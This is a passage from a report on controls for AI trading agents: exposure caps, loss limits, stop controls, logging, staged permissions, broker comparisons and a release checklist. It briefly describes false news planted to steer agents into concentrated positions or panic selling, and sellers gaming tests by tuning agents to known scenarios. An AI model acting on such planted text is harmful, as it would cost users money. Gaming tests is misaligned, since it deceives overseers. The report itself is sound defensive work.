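Someone may also deliberately publish false news or text designed to steer an agent. No filter catches all of it, so the account needs limits that work even when the agent acts on false information. In the *TradeTrap* tests, false news cut the flexible agent's return from 11.6% to 5.3%, and the agent at one point held 77% of its account in one stock. The fixed-sequence agent also received false news but never put more than 19% in one stock, and its account never fell more than 1% from a peak. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's structure, not to any ability to recognise false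 news.

Repeated orders often happen because the connection drops before the broker's reply arrives, and the agent sends the order again. If the agent gives each intended trade a unique number and reuses it when retrying, the broker can recognise the second request and execute only one. Coinbase uses this method for payments that agents make for data, and warns that retrying with a new number can reserve the money twice.

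Agents also need a cap on orders per hour, because a unique number will not stop one that makes a new decision to buy the same thing every minute. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

### Limits for a $2,000 account

Suppose a user opens a separate account for an agent, deposits $2,000, and gives the agent an API key that can trade but not withdraw. A 5% cap limits the agent to $100 on any one event. That buys 239 Kalshi contracts priced at 40 cents each, after fees.

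The cap has to count related contracts together. An agent that expects a central bank to cut rates might spend $100 on a cut in March, $100 on a lower rate in April and $100 on at least two cuts this year. Each order would pass a cap on single contracts, but one surprise decision could lose all $300, or 15% of the account. A cap that counted the three together would allow $100 in total. Related positions also caused the Grok account's sudden loss on Kalshi.

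An exchange's own categories will group some related contracts but miss others, such as contracts on an election and on a company's share price. If the seller is unsure whether two contracts are related, it is safer to count them together.

The user also needs a limit on total losses. If it is $400, the pre-trade check should allow an order only when:

losses so far + most the open positions could lose + most the new order could lose ≤ $400

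If the agent has lost $250 and has $100 at risk in open positions, its next order can risk at most $50. An event contract can't lose more than its price and fees, so these trades can never take the account below $1,600. Leverage makes the worst loss harder to calculate, which is a good reason to switch it off.

Four losses of $100 in a row would stop the agent. If its contracts win half the time, one user in 16 would reach this limit in the first four events, even if the agent is sound. The user should read the log before restarting the agent, and should not raise the limit just to win the money back.

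### Why a stop-loss at 50 cents can fail

A stop-loss is an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Suppose the agent buys 100 contracts on a candidate at 60 cents, for $60, and sets a stop-loss at 50 cents. The user expects to lose at most $10. Then the candidate withdraws and the price jumps from 58 cents to zero. Nobody offers to buy at any price in between, so the user loses the full $60.

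The loss is greater if the seller uses the stop-loss to decide how much to buy. A rule to "risk 5% per trade" might treat each of these contracts as risking only 10 cents, which would let the $2,000 account buy 1,000 contracts for $600. The account would then lose $600 instead of $100 in the same jump. The cap should therefore apply to the full purchase price.

A stop-loss can still help when prices move gradually. But in a thin market it can sell too early, because one cancelled buy offer may briefly drop the best price to 49 cents.

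### Stopping the agent and keeping a log

A stop control should block new orders, cancel open ones and then list what the user still holds. Suppose an agent has offered to buy 200 contracts at 45 cents. The user stops the agent, but the offer stays in the order book. If bad news then cuts each contract's value to 10 cents and another trader accepts the offer, the user loses $70 even though the agent has stopped.

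The control should not sell everything automatically, because a forced sale in a thin market can cost more than waiting. It should also work from the broker's app when the AI app is closed or unresponsive. Coinbase warns that clearing a chat does not revoke an agent's access.

For each decision, the log should show:

- The user's instruction and the model version.
- The data the agent used, with the time of each item.
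- The order it requested, and any approval.
- The result of each pre-trade check, including refused orders.
- The broker's reply.

Records of refused orders are worth keeping because a sudden rise in refusals may be the first sign of a fault. The AI company and the broker each hold part of this information, so the seller should make sure that customers can export both parts and match them.

FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, recommends detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, notes that the report also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. This advice seems aimed at agents that brokers use in their own operations, but it contrasts sharply with products built to trade. The report also leaves open what the SEC expects. The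 House letter from Rep. Foster's office (2026) had asked the SEC about several of these controls in June.

### Changing the model and giving the agent more freedom

A new model can change how a trading agent behaves even if the broker changes nothing. When Coinbase tested orders through several AI apps, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. A user who switches apps could lose a confirmation step without noticing. Cheaper models also sometimes chose the wrong product, such as one priced in dollars instead of a dollar-linked coin.

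The seller should keep a set of test instructions with the correct order for each, and run them several times on the new model before customers get it. The seller should also tell customers about the change in advance, and the agent should go back to asking for approval until they choose otherwise. The broker may not know when a linked agent's model has changed, so it could require the AI app to send the model's name and version with each order.

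A new customer's agent should also be given permissions in stages. Webull has a read-only mode that lets an agent do research but not trade, according to Miczulski. The next stages could be simulated trades, real trades that the user approves, and then automatic trades under a low cap. Yan's permission experiment showed that approval is a weak safeguard on its own, so the caps should apply at every stage.

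An agent's readiness to move up a stage is better judged by whether its orders match its instructions than by its profit, which may be luck. If an agent makes no errors in n orders, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A clean run of 100 orders is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, or one or two errors a week at ten orders a day. A clean run of 300 orders lowers that limit to 1%.

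### When many agents make the same trade

Limits on one account can't prevent thousands of accounts from selling at once. Wang and Saxena tested three recent models, and all of them sold their whole position after reading one false headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for sharp price moves did not start in any of 300 runs.

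In another simulation, without false news, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts that did not wait for the model, together with hard loss limits set outside the model, removed both effects.

Real customers use different models and give them different instructions, so the simulation probably overstates the danger. Miczulski calls this kind of herding speculative and says nobody has tested it at scale. Still, agents trading real money rushed into one token in Barton and colleagues' memecoin contest.

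The risk is easier to see in event contracts. If a seller has 300 customers and each agent buys $100 of the same contract, the orders add up to $30,000, about five times the total volume of the median Polymarket market. The seller should combine its customers' orders before sending them, limit the total to a share of the contracts on offer, and divide the contracts it buys fairly among customers. The broker can do the same for agents from different sellers.

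### How Robinhood, Coinbase and Public compare

| Control | Robinhood, linked agent | Coinbase | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | All the customer's Robinhood accounts | The portfolios the customer approves | Content the customer enters, account information and outside data |
| Where it can trade | One separate account | A separate portfolio for ordinary crypto; the default portfolio for US futures | The customer's brokerage and crypto accounts |
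| Limit on orders | The money in the account; no order cap in its published guides | Caps per order and per 24 hours, if the customer sets them | The customer's instructions; no separate cap in the agreement |
| Approval | Optional, and not yet available to every customer | Depends on the AI app | Once, when the customer activates the agent |
| Moving money out | No crypto transfers | No withdrawals, but payments of up to about $5 each for data | Instructions can include money transfers |
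| How to stop it | Disconnect in the app | Revoke access, or set a cap to zero | Pause or end the agent |

Coinbase has the strongest limits on orders. It enforces them on its own servers and says, "Your prompt can't change them, and neither can the agent." But there is no cap until the customer sets one, and the caps do not cover fees or currency conversions. When Coinbase launched the product in June, it promised limits on trade size "soon", so early customers did not have them.

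Robinhood separates the agent's money well, but a linked agent can still see the customer's account numbers and order history, even in accounts where it can't trade. Robinhood could clearly build a spending cap, since the agent credit card it launched the same day has one that only the customer controls. For its own in-app agents, Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default.

Public has the best protection against misread instructions. Its software turns the customer's request into confirmation screens before anything runs, and FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* describes a full history of what the agent does afterwards. But after that first confirmation, Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* does not provide for notice or approval before each transaction, so a mistake the customer misses at the start can repeat until someone pauses the agent.

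A cautious customer would want Robinhood's separate account, Coinbase's caps and Public's confirmation screens in one product. None of the three companies offers all of these protections for every kind of trade.

### Paying for errors

Public tells customers to report a wrong transaction to its support team, but makes them responsible for limiting the loss. It also caps most of its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which could be nothing if the service was free. Robinhood reviews disputed trades, which helps establish what happened, but it does not promise compensation.

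A fair process would compensate customers when an order broke a stated limit or differed from what they confirmed, but not when a trade followed their instructions and lost money. Suppose a customer confirms 100 contracts at 40 cents and the agent buys 1,000 on Kalshi. If the customer sells the extra 900 at 37 cents, they lose $27 on the price difference and about $30 in fees, so the agent's seller would owe them about $57.

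The customer should have to keep or reject the extra contracts within a short time, such as one business day. Otherwise, the customer could wait to see how the contracts perform, then keep any profit or claim back any loss. Sellers should cover these losses even if language-model agents will always make some mistakes, because sellers, unlike a single customer, can reduce the mistakes and set money aside for the rest.

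### Independent tests and a public register

An independent tester could open an account like any customer and check whether the controls work. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. If banks have these gaps, small bot sellers probably do too.

The cost is manageable for a large broker but could be heavy for a small seller. A test with 20 scenarios, each run ten times with 20 decisions per run, would require 4,000 decisions. For a system of seven agents, model calls alone would cost $2,000 to $8,000 at Nguyen and Pham's rates. A seller with 100 customers paying $49 a month takes in $4,900 a month. Sellers whose accounts have very low caps could take a shorter test.

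Sellers could also game the test by tuning an agent to known scenarios, or by submitting one version and selling another. Testers should keep some scenarios secret and buy the product without warning the seller, rather than rely on documents. In Wang and Saxena's review, four of the seven code releases lacked a component that the paper or documentation described. A language model also rated the designs, but it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the judgments, so automating the tests would not be a good way to save money.

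A "tested" badge could make customers trust the agent too much, since an agent can stay within every limit and still lose money. The badge should list what the tester checked, such as "refuses orders above your limit", and include a notice that the test did not measure profit.

A public register of live results would fill that gap. Brokers could supply each product's loss rate and median return from their own records, which should include closed accounts. An exchange may not know which seller runs which account when bots use API keys, so sellers would have to register their keys.

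A register can also mislead. A seller could rename an agent after a bad year, and a ranking would send customers to whichever agent had been luckiest. The register should therefore keep results under the company's name, leave out rankings and publish a product's results only once it has at least a year of them. Regulators should start with the tests, because a tester can check a stop control in an afternoon and the seller can fix it within weeks, while results take much longer to become meaningful.

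### Release checklist

A seller should complete these steps in order before customers use the agent with real money. A reviewer can repeat most of them with a small account.

1. Open a separate account and deposit only the trial amount.
2. Try to withdraw money through the agent's key or connection. The attempt must fail.
3. Set limits per order, per event and on total losses, outside the model.
4. Send an order that breaks each limit, including one split across related contracts. The check must refuse them all.
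5. Send one order twice with the same number. Only one may go through.
6. In a simulation, give the agent an old price and a false list of positions. The pre-trade check must use the broker's current records.
7. Leave an order waiting, close the AI app and use the stop control. The broker must cancel the order and accept no new ones.
8. Export the log and use it to explain one completed trade and one refused order.
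9. Record the model version and run the saved test instructions. Repeat this after every model change.
10. Add up the orders of all expected customers and compare them with the contracts usually on offer.
11. Publish the error-compensation terms, then report a test error and time the reply.
12. Start customers in read-only mode, then require approval for each trade. Allow automatic trading only after 300 orders in a row have matched their instructions, and keep the caps on.
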